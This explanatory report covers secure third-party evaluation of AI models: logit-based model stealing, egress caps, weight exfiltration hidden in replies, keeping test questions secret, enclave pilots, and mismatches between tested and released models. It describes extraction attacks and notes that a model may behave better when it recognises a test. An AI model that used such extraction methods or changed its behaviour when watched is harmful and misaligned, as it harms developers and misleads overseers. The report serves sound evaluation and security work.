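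Wagh and colleagues write that the LinkedIn researchers could not have run their queries successfully without the mock data, but that it sometimes misled them. The mock data was smaller than the real data and followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. The researchers had to learn what the real data looked like through repeated requests. Similarly, `read_answer` could work on a mock model's short answers but fail on the real model's long ones, and the result would be full of unreadable replies. Making a mock more realistic can also reveal too much. A mock dataset can safely copy the real one's columns and size, but a mock model with the same layers as the real one would reveal its architecture. The developer can avoid this by matching only the inputs the model accepts and the kinds of output it returns.

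The procedure suits exploratory work poorly, because an investigator looking for unexpected behaviour decides what to ask next after reading the last reply. In practice, the investigator submits a long series of nearly identical requests or asks for all the raw replies. The owner can approve a number of runs in advance, and an example policy in OpenMined's documentation allows ten. The owner can also release a sample, as EleutherAI suggests for the documents its search missed, so that the evaluator could read a few and improve the method. Neither option is as good as an open conversation with the model, so an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to look for should ask for ordinary query access first and then write scripts for what it finds.

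Agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by running programs or using websites, are harder still. The reviewer can read the script that starts the test but can't approve the model's commands in advance, because the model writes them during the run. PySyft lets a researcher request more computing power or a container with particular software, which is enough for tools that work offline. With internet access, data could leave in ways the reviewer can't rule out by reading the script. If the developer blocks the network, the model may fail tasks it could otherwise do, and the evaluator may report a score that is low because of the sandbox. The evaluator should check the log for failed connections and count those tasks separately from the ones the model attempted with working tools. The developer can also put imitations of the necessary websites inside the sandbox, or allow connections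 to a short list of addresses and record them. Both take preparation and often produce a long transcript that somebody has to read before release.

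## Limiting what the answers reveal about the model

Even when the weights stay on the developer's servers, the model's answers can reveal information about it, because it computes every answer from those weights. A single score reveals almost nothing about the model's design, but a large collection of precise scores can reveal part of it. Two research teams independently showed this on closed OpenAI models in 2024. Most ways of limiting such leaks also have drawbacks for the evaluator.

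### What many answers give away together

In its last step, a language model computes a list of logits, z = Wg. Here g is the hidden vector, a list of h numbers that depends on the prompt, and W is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model's width, h, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens or more.

Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a width of two, and that a hidden vector (a, b) gives the tokens the logits a, b, a + b, 2a − b and b − a. Three prompts might produce these values:

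| Prompt | Hidden vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Third | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 4 |

The third row of logits is twice the first minus the second. Every later row will also be a mix of the first two, because two numbers determine all five logits. Someone who sees only the logits can infer from this that the width is two. Likewise, however many logit vectors someone collects from a real model, no more than h of them are linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. Interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the limit applies to probabilities too.

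Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found the widths of all five, which OpenAI confirmed. Two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20 in total, the researchers also recovered the whole matrix W for both, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish those two widths. They didn't extract W from these versions, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

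W is one layer and a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more of the model and no immediate practical consequences of learning W. The width gives a rough and unreliable indication of a model's size, which developers prefer to hide. Finlayson and colleagues measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo but guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the measurement. From that they inferred about 7 billion active parameters, but noted that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters at a time.

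### What providers changed and what later work found

OpenAI and Google did not return full lists of logits, but users could cause the leak by combining two ordinary functions. One gave log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let users raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens. Both companies changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer offer the functions that the original attack used. In late 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that gave users log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

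The higher access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside testing include scores that providers have withdrawn from customers. Hiding the scores also removes a check on the developer. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a model's outputs occupy a subspace that works as a signature and can reveal that a provider has changed the model.

Later work has looked beyond the last layer. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that someone with a model's full next-token probabilities can efficiently learn to reproduce its behaviour if the model has the low-rank structure described here. The result is theoretical, and few public interfaces offer that much access, but an evaluator at the highest access level might have it.

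Nie and colleagues also measured how much of a model's skill imitators can copy from different kinds of answers. They trained a small model on school mathematics, which raised its result on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then trained copies of the original model to imitate it. An imitator that received only the top scores on the same problems recovered 12% of the gain. With full scores it recovered 56%, and with 2,000 worked answers in plain text, 96%. For programming, imitators recovered a little under half of the gain from either top scores or full scores, and all of it from text. The imitators started from the same model as their teacher, which made their task easier than a competitor's would be. Even so, withholding scores seems to protect a model's design better than its skills, which users can copy from its text.

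### How much data a test carries out

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it at 1 megabyte per second would take about 23 days. The list below compares the model's size with the amount of data the test of 400 questions might return, assuming replies of 2,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, four bytes per token of text, four bytes per score and a width of 4,096.

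| What leaves the server | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Four counts | 23 bits | Under a second |
| The text of all replies | 3.2 MB | 3 seconds |
| The top five scores and their tokens, at every token | 32 MB | 32 seconds |
| All logits, at one token per question | 320 MB | 5 minutes |
| Activations from one layer, at every token | 6.6 GB | 1.8 hours |
| All logits, at every token | 640 GB | 7.4 days |
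| The weights | 2 TB | 23 days |

One full logit vector takes 800 kilobytes, whereas the top five scores with their tokens take about 40 bytes. An egress cap, which limits how much data may leave the server, can therefore let ordinary results through while blocking a copy of the weights. A cap of 100 megabytes for the whole test would allow the outputs in the first three rows of the table. An evaluator who needs activations at every token would have to run the analysis on the developer's servers and take away only the result.

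A cap matters more when the evaluator submits its own code, which runs close to the weights, than when it only sends prompts. The worst case is an attacker who controls the server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers such an attacker, who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, checking the replies against what the model should have produced slowed the theft more than 200-fold. With that slowdown, the 23 days would become more than 12 years.

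An egress cap can't protect other secrets that take only a few bits to reveal. A model's width fits in 13 bits if it is below 8,192. One bit can reveal whether a particular document was in the training data, and if the document is a patient's medical record or a pirated book, that bit may be all the developer needed to hide. An evaluator may be able to infer it without asking, because models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on than to similar text that is new to them.

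### Controls and what they cost the evaluator

The simplest control is to return fewer values. For the 400 questions, the evaluator needs scores for only four tokens, the letters A to D. However many replies the evaluator collects, a matrix with four scores per reply has rank at most four, whatever the model's width. Carlini and colleagues say their method needs at least as many scores per prompt as the model's width. The four tokens have to stay fixed, because an evaluator who could choose new ones for each query could collect the scores for the rest. With only these four scores, the evaluator can't see when the model put most of its probability on the start of a refusal, so the interface should also return the total probability of all other tokens. Returning scores for a fixed set of tokens doesn't work for open-ended answers, where nobody knows in advance which tokens matter.

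Rounding log-probabilities to two decimals changes each probability by at most about 0.5%, which hardly affects an evaluator. It makes it harder to smuggle messages out in the digits, as it does for submitted scripts, but it probably doesn't hide the model's width. When Boyle and colleagues raised half of the scores of the open model Mistral-7B by 0.1, the width was still plainly visible. Raising them by 1.0 hid it, but rounding coarse enough to cause errors that large would make the scores nearly useless.

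Adding noise also makes the answers less useful. Fresh noise on each reply gives little protection, because someone can repeat the prompt and average the noise away. Boyle and colleagues therefore derived the noise from a secret key and the model's hidden vector, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise. The simplest versions that hid the model's width lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 57.8% to between 44.8% and 55.3%. A better version, which first transforms the model's output scores without changing their order, reached 56.6%.

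That small loss is misleading for evaluators. MMLU scores depend only on which option the model ranks first, and the better version keeps the ranking mostly intact by distorting the probabilities. The total variation distance between the old and new probabilities, which is the share of probability that has to move from some tokens to others, was 0.50. An evaluator counting right answers would barely notice, but one measuring how close the model came to a dangerous answer would get meaningless numbers. For an approved evaluator, exact scores for a few named tokens are better than noisy scores for all of them.

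Query budgets are hard to enforce on a public service because the provider has to track everyone's queries and users can open several accounts. They are easier to enforce on a few named evaluators. However, 2,000 worked answers were enough to copy the mathematics skill, while estimating the frequency of an answer that appears once in 1,000 replies to within 10% takes about 100,000 replies. A budget small enough to prevent imitation would therefore rule out such a test. A contract that forbids training on the replies would probably work better. Hurel and colleagues propose banning evaluators from logging data in a way that would allow imitation. But evaluators need transcripts to defend their findings, so the ban should apply to using the data for imitation, not to storing it.

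Aggregate results hide individual replies, but comparing two totals can reveal information about a single record. If 41 training documents mention a pathogen, but only 40 do when the search leaves out one document, that document mentions it. Differential privacy, which LinkedIn used to protect its records, addresses this by adding noise with a stated privacy budget. A procedure has a budget of ε if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For a count, noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough.

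With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a document was in the data could become at most 62% sure after seeing the noisy count. Budgets add up, so ten such counts have a total budget of 5, which could make the same person more than 99% sure. A cap on the total budget, like the one in the recommender-system project, limits how sure they can become.

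Suppose the evaluator wants to know how many training documents contain any of its 400 questions. With noise of this size, it could distinguish 40 documents from none but not one from none, and a single document containing the whole answer key would spoil the test. In this case the evaluator should insist on an exact count, which exposes no third party's private text because the questions belong to the evaluator. A privacy budget of this kind also does not hide the width, because it protects single records and the width affects every answer.

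The developer can also log every query and look for suspicious patterns. This does not change the results, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade existing detection tools. The log also gives the developer a copy of the evaluator's questions.

### Risks that output limits leave open

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into eight categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by imitation.
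- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for instance by inserting a hidden trigger.
- Jailbreak: someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- Weaponisation: someone uses the model's abilities to do harm.
- Accidental exposure: somebody reveals sensitive material by mistake.
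- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: access continues after the agreed period.

The analysis largely leaves out harm that a model causes by misbehaving on its own. Its matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps indirectly. A dash means no rating.

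| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, writing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
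| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Output limits mostly address theft and partly address reconstruction. They do little to prevent misuse of a version without safeguards, because instructions for making something dangerous may take up only a few kilobytes. An evaluator that receives only counts never holds the dangerous answers, but it also can't check how the script graded them. If the evaluator does receive the answers, the developer has to rely on controls over people. Hurel and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, making logins expire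 automatically and requiring evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

Findings can leak too. A record of which prompts got past the model's refusals would help anyone who wants to do the same, and the matrix rates accidental exposure of evaluation results as high, the same rating it gives training data. The developer can't solve this by returning less, because the purpose of the test is to produce these findings. Evaluators have to store them securely and delete what they no longer need.

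Evaluators who work for several developers can also carry knowledge between competitors. In Carlini and colleagues' study, for example, nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so a rival's employees learned the width of an OpenAI model. OpenAI had agreed to the study, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards, but they still know the width, and only their promise keeps it private. Hurel and colleagues propose non-compete clauses and sharing secrets only with those who need them. A clause that stopped an evaluator from testing rival models would also prevent comparisons between them, so a ban on reusing what the evaluator learned would be better.

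### Whether evaluators have caused leaks

Hurel and colleagues illustrate their categories with real cases, but hardly any involve an evaluator. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models through ordinary queries. Prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about its computing infrastructure. Attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to reach its customers' data. A contractor for Anthropic left open a folder listing websites for use in fine-tuning, though apparently no one misused it. Only the LLaMA leak of 2023 involved approved outside researchers, and Meta had given them the weights.

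None of these cases involved a leak by an evaluator with structured access. This is weak evidence that such access is safe, because companies disclose few incidents and few evaluators have had deep access to a closed model. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical, and they recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. The record supports withholding copies of the weights much more strongly than it supports refusing an evaluator four scores per question.

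## Keeping the evaluator's test questions from the developer

Output limits protect the developer, but the evaluator also has something to protect, because ordinary query access gives the developer all 400 biology questions.

### What goes wrong when the developer has the questions

The most familiar problem is contamination, where test questions end up in a later model's training data. Suppose a model would answer half of 100 questions correctly on its own, but has learned the answers to 30 of them from logged queries. It gets those 30 right and half of the other 70, so it scores 65%. In general, a model with a true score of p that has learned the answers to a share f of the questions scores p + f(1 − p). Weaker models gain more, so the test also becomes worse at telling models apart. With the same 30 questions leaked, a model with a true score of 20% gets 44%, while one with a true score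 of 90% gets 93%.

An evaluator can look for contamination by writing 100 new questions of the same difficulty. The model that scored 65 on the old questions would score about 50 on the new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the evaluator would probably detect the leak. If only ten questions had leaked, the old score would be 55, and the evaluator couldn't distinguish the 5-point difference from chance.

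Trask and colleagues, in their report on the Google DeepMind pilot, cite two papers on how common and how large the effect is. Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for leaked benchmark questions in 31 models, and Trask and colleagues read the results as strong evidence of leakage in about half of them. MINT Research's news digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) checked that claim and found that the paper's summary mentions substantial instances but gives no fraction. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that the inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. Xu and colleagues studied mathematics benchmarks that anyone could download, so their work is weak evidence of how often private questions leak through a developer's logs.

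On a safety test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20 of 100 prompts, and its developer trains it to refuse 30 of the prompts, chosen at random. The expected number of harmful replies falls to 14, although the model may be just as likely to give harmful replies to requests worded differently. On the 400 biology questions, where correct answers make a model look more dangerous, a developer who knew the questions could remove only the facts they test and leave the rest of the model's biology knowledge intact.

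Developers can also inflate a model's score without training on any questions. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best result. (MINT Research identifies the company as Meta.) If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true score. On the 400 questions, with a true score of 143, that would be about 19 extra correct answers. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, because the developer only needs the scores. The evaluator also has to limit how many versions it tests, or report every result.

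Leaks of hazardous questions can also help criminals. A good question about a pathogen may point to a step that experts find difficult, and the answer key explains how to get past it. Every log that contains these questions or answers is another place where somebody could steal them. Isaac and colleagues expect hidden questions to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A government evaluator may also have based its questions on information it isn't allowed to share.

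Privacy also matters because, as Bucknall and colleagues argue, it is difficult to fully trust evaluators' independence or results without it. A developer that reads the queries as they arrive learns what the evaluator suspects before the test is over. It could then fix the specific failures being tested without fixing the general weakness, or start disputing the method partway through. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission for the next test may also avoid awkward questions if it knows the developer is reading them.

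### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, told critics on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. He acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open about the arrangement, which its contract had barred it from disclosing until around the time of the o3 announcement.

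OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said that the company had neither trained on the problems nor used them to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the released model differed from the one it announced, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

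No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But with only a verbal agreement, outsiders couldn't confirm that it hadn't, and even an honest developer couldn't have proved it. Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. A set of 50 can reveal a large leak but not a small one, because the score of a model that solves 25% of such problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

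ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, keeps separate hidden sets of puzzles for different kinds of entrant. In its public contest, entrants submit programs that run without an internet connection, so the private puzzles never leave the organisers' environment. Companies with closed models won't submit them, so ARC Prize tests those models through the companies' own interfaces. It uses another set for this, which it calls semi-private because the puzzles pass through the companies' servers. How far a semi-private score can be trusted therefore depends partly on how the companies handle that data.

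Even the fully private puzzles have leaked a little. In its report on the 2024 contest, ARC Prize estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles over several years, and warned that each score reveals some information about them. For example, an entrant could submit two programs that differ on one type of puzzle and see whether the score changes. Hidden questions therefore become less reliable as tests with repeated use, although much more slowly than questions that the developer can read.

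### Options from a promise to an enclave

The arrangements below run roughly from weakest to strongest protection for the questions.

| Arrangement | Does the developer receive the questions? | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to log or train | Yes | The developer's word, and its control over every team that handles the queries |
| Zero-retention terms | Yes, for as long as it takes to answer them | That the developer's systems delete everything the contract covers |
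| Reserve set, used once | Yes, during the test | That nobody at the developer saw the questions earlier |
| Rotation, with new questions each time | Yes, each set in turn | The same, and that the new questions are as hard as the old ones |
| Model hosted by the evaluator | No | Its own security, and that the copy is the real model |
| Enclave that neither side can read | No | The chip maker, the software inside, and whoever verifies the attestation |

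A developer can break a sincere promise by accident, because large companies keep logs for debugging, billing and safety, and the team that collects training data may not know what another team has promised. Developers can filter published benchmark questions out of their training data, but to recognise unpublished questions they would need to keep a copy, or at least a fingerprint, of each one.

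Zero-retention terms turn the promise into a contract, which gives the evaluator a legal claim if it can prove a breach, but it usually can't because it has no view of the developer's servers. Google employees have described the record of such terms in two ways. In an announcement, Isaac and colleagues write that zero-logging and contracts have long kept outside test prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, a group that includes Isaac and both co-authors of the announcement, write that the same measures could fail to prevent accidental leaks into training. Both may be true, but an outside evaluator can't confirm the first. An evaluator with hazardous questions should also check whether the terms make an exception for prompts that the developer's filters flag as misuse, since its questions are likely to be flagged.

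An evaluator using a reserve set accepts that the developer will see the questions, but ensures that this happens too late to affect the score. This protects one result, but it doesn't keep hazardous content from the developer, and the evaluator needs a new test for the next model. A developer that saves the questions can also use them to patch the model between the test and the release.

Rotation repeats this for every test, which takes a lot of questions. MLCommons says it built its AILuminate safety benchmark with reserve prompts so that it could rotate them. Suppose our evaluator splits its 400 questions at random into four sets of 100 and uses one for each new model. For a model that gets about 36% right, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points, and the questions run out after four tests. The evaluator could instead replace only 100 questions each time and compare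 the model's scores on the new questions and the other 300. If the model got 36% of the new questions right and 60% of the old ones, the gap would be more than four standard errors, which would be good evidence of a leak.

Evaluators can easily host models with public weights themselves, but hosting a closed model moves the whole risk to its developer. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator its frontier weights in readable form so that the evaluator could protect a benchmark. Even when a test requires the weights, they write, a developer usually shares them only with evaluators it has close ties to, such as its own employees.

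An enclave, whose memory the chip encrypts, is meant to spare both sides this choice. The pilots in 2024 and 2026 were attempts to do this between real organisations.

### The 2024 pilot

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in detail in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the confidential material. Each organisation had its own server, and the enclave ran on a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip.

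The model and the questions travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections once staff at both organisations had approved the researcher's code. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher who had started it, and shut down. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the model and the questions, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%.

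The 71 seconds don't show how long a serious evaluation would take, because the test used only five questions and a tiny model. The other 27 minutes are more informative, because people have to agree on the code whatever the size of the test. Those minutes don't include setting up the servers and opening the firewalls between the organisations. Participants also found the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something like the padlock browsers display for secure websites.

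The reviewers could see the model's architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. OpenMined's team listed hiding the architecture and running the procedure on clusters of many chips as problems to solve.

### The 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenMined, MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. AVERI used AILuminate prompts from MLCommons's reserve. These covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

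The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. Google streamed the weights into it, and both sides used PySyft to submit and approve code. AVERI encrypted its prompts before they entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the replies, which its staff graded. OpenMined states that Google could see neither evaluator's prompts or responses. Because AVERI's staff saw the full replies and not just a score, they could judge them in context.

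The public knows little about the results. Trask and colleagues report neither the number of prompts nor a score. According to MINT Research, which summarises the *AVERI Pilot Report* by AVERI's Carly Tryens, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale quantitative ones. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure works, but outsiders cannot learn from it how safe Gemini is. MINT Research also reports that AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

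Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, based on NVIDIA's 2023 measurements, and don't report a figure from the pilot. Like the 2024 team, they found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

Besides the unchecked parts of Google's code and Google's role in verifying the attestation, Trask and colleagues mention as a weakness that outsiders can't rebuild the exact version of the enclave's operating system that ran. Its source code is open, but the build requires private signing keys. AVERI could compare the software's fingerprint with the value that Google publishes, but it had to rely on Google, and on an outside validation of the build process, for assurance that this value corresponded to the source code.

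Google's part in the pilot also weakens one of the method's assumptions. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, so a user is safe if collusion is unlikely. That is reassuring when the cloud provider has no interest in the data, but in this pilot the provider was Google, the company from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. AVERI therefore relied on Intel, NVIDIA and the enclave's software to stop Google from reading the prompts on its own machine. In 2024, neither party owned the cloud. But putting Gemini's weights on Azure would have required Google to trust a competitor's data centre with an asset worth far more than the prompts, and a developer may reasonably refuse to do that.

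The participants call the pilot the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Only their own statements support this claim, and Trask and colleagues are more cautious than the announcements, writing that they "believe" it is the first. The closest earlier example is in medicine. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reported three weeks earlier that the MedPerf platform could test medical models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. Trask and colleagues cite MedPerf as earlier work, so their claim is narrower and covers one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark.

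"Frontier-class" is a generous label for this model. Google described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it had been on general release for over a year. It fitted on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips, all in enclaves and exchanging encrypted data. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

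### When the developer cannot watch for misuse

Developers monitor queries for misuse, and an evaluator's questions about pathogens look much like requests for help with a weapon. If the developer can't see the questions, it can't tell whether an evaluator is testing the model or misusing it, or whether an attacker has stolen the evaluator's login. It then can't cut off a suspicious user the way it could on an ordinary service.

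Trask and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, and their pilot largely avoided it because anybody with an account could already query Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The conflict is much more serious for the evaluator in our example, who wants an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Someone who could query that model in secret could add a request for a complete weapons protocol to the 400 questions, and nobody else would see the answer.

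The simplest safeguard is to limit the output. The developer approves a script that releases only the letter the model chose for each of the 400 prompts. With four options, each answer takes two bits, so the whole output is 800 bits, or 100 bytes, which is too little to contain a weapons protocol. This safeguard doesn't work if the evaluator needs the text of the model's answers, as AVERI did.

The two sides could also put a filter inside the enclave after both had inspected it. The filter would stop the run if a prompt was too long, lacked four answer options or fell outside the agreed subject, and would report only the number of rejected prompts to the developer. It could enforce a format, but it couldn't determine the purpose of a question about a pathogen, since a tester and a criminal might ask it in the same words.

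Where the evaluator needs full replies from a dangerous model, the remaining safeguards rely on people. A cleared official at a government institute could read the questions and confirm that they belong to a real test. Or the enclave could produce an encrypted record of the whole session, with the key split between the evaluator and that institute, so that they could open it together if somebody raised a concern. The record would help a later investigation and may deter a dishonest evaluator, but it wouldn't stop misuse as it happens. For a sufficiently dangerous model, a developer could fairly insist on the short outputs, or on having the evaluator's staff work under supervision on its premises.

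### Whether a secret test is a good test

Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes the test harder to criticise. A developer that never sees the test can't point out any mistakes in the answer key or any questions that have little to do with real danger. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues list contamination as only one of many faults in benchmarks, alongside biased datasets, poor documentation and failures to separate real differences from noise. Enclaves don't help with these other faults. *Auditor in a Box*, a post on tools for third-party auditing, makes the related point that an enclave proves the agreed code ran, whatever that code does, so the two sides first have to agree on what it should do.

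An evaluator can have its questions checked without showing them to the developer. Outside biologists could answer a sample under a confidentiality agreement, and if they often disagree with the answer key, the key is probably wrong. The evaluator could also run the test on open models whose abilities are already known and publish those scores for comparison. It could release retired questions unless they are hazardous. The developer could then contest old results, and the evaluator would have a reason to be careful with new ones. For most tests, the evaluator can also publish how it wrote and scored the questions without revealing them.

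The model always reads the questions, and it may recognise them as a test even if it has never seen them before. Four hundred multiple-choice questions on biology, for example, are easy to recognise. The Information reported that Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, keeping the questions secret would not be enough to make the results reliable.

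Keeping the questions secret stops a model from recognising them from its training. It may still recognise a test in other ways, so the evaluator also has to make its prompts look more like ordinary use and read the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Secrecy makes realistic prompts harder to write, because the developer knows best what ordinary use looks like. The developer could share anonymised examples of real requests, and the evaluator could base its prompts on them without revealing what it wrote.

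### Attacks on the enclave

Researchers have repeatedly broken earlier enclaves. The 2024 team mentions attacks that sampled data from inside processors, attacks that disturbed a chip to cause errors, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as the time a computation takes. The team argues that finding and fixing these flaws made processor enclaves more trustworthy, but notes that enclaves on graphics chips were still in public testing at the time. It also warns that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. The companies that run the cloud also have physical access to the machines, which few other attackers have.

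Without an enclave, the evaluator would usually send its questions in plain text, and the developer could read them without attacking anything. An enclave eliminates accidental leaks, such as a forgotten log ending up in a training set. Anyone who still wanted the questions would have to break into the machine deliberately, at some expense and with legal consequences if caught. An enclave is less attractive to the developer, because a successful attack on one outside its control could expose the model's weights, which otherwise never leave its own servers.

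An evaluator can reduce its risk by combining the methods. It can send only one set of questions into the enclave, keep the others offline, and later compare scores on the used and unused sets. A breach of the enclave would then expose 100 questions instead of 400, and an unexplained jump in scores on the used set would be a reason to suspect a breach.

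## Checking that the right model and the right test were run

A score of 143 out of 400 describes the model file that was tested, but people will use it to judge a product that the developer releases weeks later and may keep changing. An evaluator who never sees the weights needs some other way to tell whether the tested model and the released model are the same.

### How the tested and released models come apart

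In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, the site behind the Chatbot Arena ranking. That put it second. Users soon complained that the model they could download did worse than the one on the leaderboard. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that users had voted on. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the customised model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. The released version later ranked 32nd. Scores on the site are often close together, so the fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

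Meta had not broken an explicit rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, despite its title, that LMArena didn't forbid customised versions and that Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. The label was accurate but still misled people who assumed that the leaderboard entry was the model they could download. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found no guarantee that a ranked version matched the one a company offers through its API. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, but LMArena's statement supports them on this point.

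Users noticed the mismatch because they could run the released model themselves. They couldn't check our evaluator's test this way, because the public can't query an unreleased model that lacks safeguards.

A model can also change after the test without anyone intending to mislead. The developer may continue training it, or keep the same weights and change the system around them. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists the system prompt, sampling settings and serving software among the choices that providers usually don't document. Suppose the version with safeguards refused 310 of the 400 questions when the evaluator tested it. If the developer later loosens a filter and the product refuses only 100, users can get answers to 210 more questions from the same weights.

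Mistakes have the same effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens. The company took weeks to find it, and meanwhile the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

### A fixed version identifier

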